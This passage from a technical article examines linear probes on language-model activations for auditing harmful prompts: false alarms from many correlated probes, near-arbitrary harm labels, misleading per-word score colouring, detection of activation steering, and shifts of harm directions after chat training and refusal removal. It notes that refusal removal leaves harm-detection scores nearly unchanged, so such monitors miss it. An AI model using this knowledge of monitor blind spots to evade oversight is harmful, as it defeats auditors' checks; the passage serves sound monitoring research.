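With f at 1% and n at 55, this gives the 42% mentioned earlier. If the probes were identical, they would all flag the same prompts and the total would stay at 1%. The table adds two cases in between, assuming that the probes' scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed and that every pair of probes is equally correlated.

| Correlation between scores | Harmless prompts flagged by at least one of 55 probes |
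|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 3% |
| 1 | 1% |

For 55 independent probes to flag no more than 1% of harmless prompts in total, each could flag only about 1 in 5,500. Setting cutoffs this strict would require tens of thousands of harmless prompts.

A low-rank set of probes avoids many of these false alarms. If harmless activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two probes' scores would equal their cosine similarity. Under that assumption, the similarity of about 0.95 implied for Llama would give a false alarm rate of roughly 3%. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the actual rate could be higher or lower.

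However, probes that agree this closely add little to what one of them would catch, and they are poor at naming the kind of harm. If the auditor labels a request with the category of the highest-scoring probe, the choice between categories i and j depends on

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + bᵢ − bⱼ

If the two weight vectors are identical, the categories' scores differ only by their constants, so the same category scores higher for every request. If the vectors are nearly identical, the label depends on the small differences between them. Shah and colleagues found by clustering that these differences do not follow CatQA's categories, so a flag could be correct even though its label, such as "phishing" or "data theft", was nearly arbitrary.

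Flagging and labelling therefore work better as separate steps. A general detector can flag harmful requests, and a second classifier can then identify the kind of harm. Training the second classifier only on harmful requests would keep it from learning features that all of them share.

### Which words score highest

An auditor may also want to know which words in a request raised the score. Shah and colleagues applied their probes to 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and listed the ten highest-scoring words for five kinds of harm at selected layers. Some words fit their category, such as "culprit" (0.96) and "website" (0.97) for employment scams. But the same list included "stopped" (0.96), "say" (0.94) and "top" (0.93), and "the" scored 0.94 for both weapons and data theft.

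They also give five examples of harmless sentences in which a word received a high score:

| Word | Harmless context | Score |
|---|---|---|
| weapon | A chef sharpening knives and "other cooking weapons" | 0.92 |
| illegal | A documentary about alcohol during Prohibition | 0.88 |
| threat | A forecast of thunderstorms | 0.85 |
| client | Someone with a new puppy | 0.83 |
| confidential | A club's secret recipe | 0.81 |

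The five examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. They resemble the alarming but harmless XSTest questions that Wang and colleagues' classifiers got wrong.

Shah and colleagues also coloured each word of a prompt by its score. In a prompt they wrote to cover all five kinds of harm, the employment-scam probe highlighted phrases such as "client files" and "collect sensitive information". Before colouring, they rescaled the scores s within each prompt and layer:

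s′ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Rescaling the scores within each prompt always gives the highest-scoring word a value of 1, even in a harmless prompt. Raw scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 produce the same colours as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The colours can therefore help locate the highest scores in a prompt, but they do not show whether the prompt is harmful. For a separate set of examples, the researchers chose prompts that contained their top-scoring words, which made convincing pictures more likely.

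A high score on a word also doesn't mean the word caused it, because the activation for "files" may reflect "confidential" earlier in the sentence. To test a word's effect, an auditor could replace it and run the prompt again. If changing "weapons" to "tools" in the chef's sentence removed the high score, "weapons" would be the cause; otherwise, the cause would be elsewhere in the sentence.

### Detecting changes to a model

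Someone may alter a model while it runs, for example by steering it. Shah and colleagues trained probes to detect random steering on Alpaca prompts. The probes worked well at most layers but were less accurate near the end of the network. They also detected steering along the dominant direction while Llama answered MMLU questions.

Probes trained on random directions can recognise steering along a different one, probably because normal activations at a layer share a component that any large rotation shortens. For instance, an activation of length 10 that lies along this component has only 8 units left along it after a 37° rotation. The probes may therefore detect that an activation is unusual without identifying the direction of steering. The random vectors were also about 64 units long before scaling, compared with one unit for the dominant direction, so much of the training data probably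 contained very large edits. Shah and colleagues did not test whether the probes would detect ablation or further training.

An auditor with access to a model's weights from before and after a permanent change can compare them directly. Harm directions might help show what the change did. Llorente-Saguer compared each model family's base version (before chat training), its chat version, and a chat version that other developers had edited to remove refusal. The detection rates in the table are for the unedited chat version at a 1% false-alarm rate.

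| Family | Angle, base to chat | Caught with chat model's own direction | Caught with base model's direction | Angle, chat to refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 64% | 60% | 21° |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 82% | 82% | 11° |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 83% | 75% | 42° |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 75% | 18% | 26° |

In Gemma, chat training rotated the harm direction by 73°. The chat model's own direction still detected harmful prompts, but the base model's direction caught only 18% of them when applied to the chat model. An operator who updated a model and kept the old probe could therefore miss most harmful prompts without noticing. These figures assume a newly chosen cutoff, so keeping the old one could make the results worse.

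The removal of refusal, which matters far more for safety, was harder to detect. The best direction's AUROC differed by at most 0.007 between the chat models and their edited versions, slightly more than the 0.003 in Llorente-Saguer's summary. A model can therefore lose its tendency to refuse while harmful requests remain about as easy to detect in its activations. Auditors who tracked only harm detection would miss the change, so they also need to check a refusal direction and the model's answers.

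The angles do not reliably separate the two kinds of change either. In Llama, removing refusal turned the direction by 42°, about as much as chat training had. Small angles may also be partly noise. When Joad and colleagues redrew the prompts, their refusal directions typically moved by 8° to 16°. Llorente-Saguer used larger samples, but a shift of 11° is still hard to interpret without refitting the direction on other prompts.

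The same method can track a model through training, as Maruyama and Pace did with OLMo 3. The auditor has to keep the prompts, layer, token position and pooling method fixed so that any shift comes from the model. The checkpoints must also come from one training run or from further training of the same model, because two networks that started from different random weights have no common coordinates, so the angle between their harm directions is meaningless.
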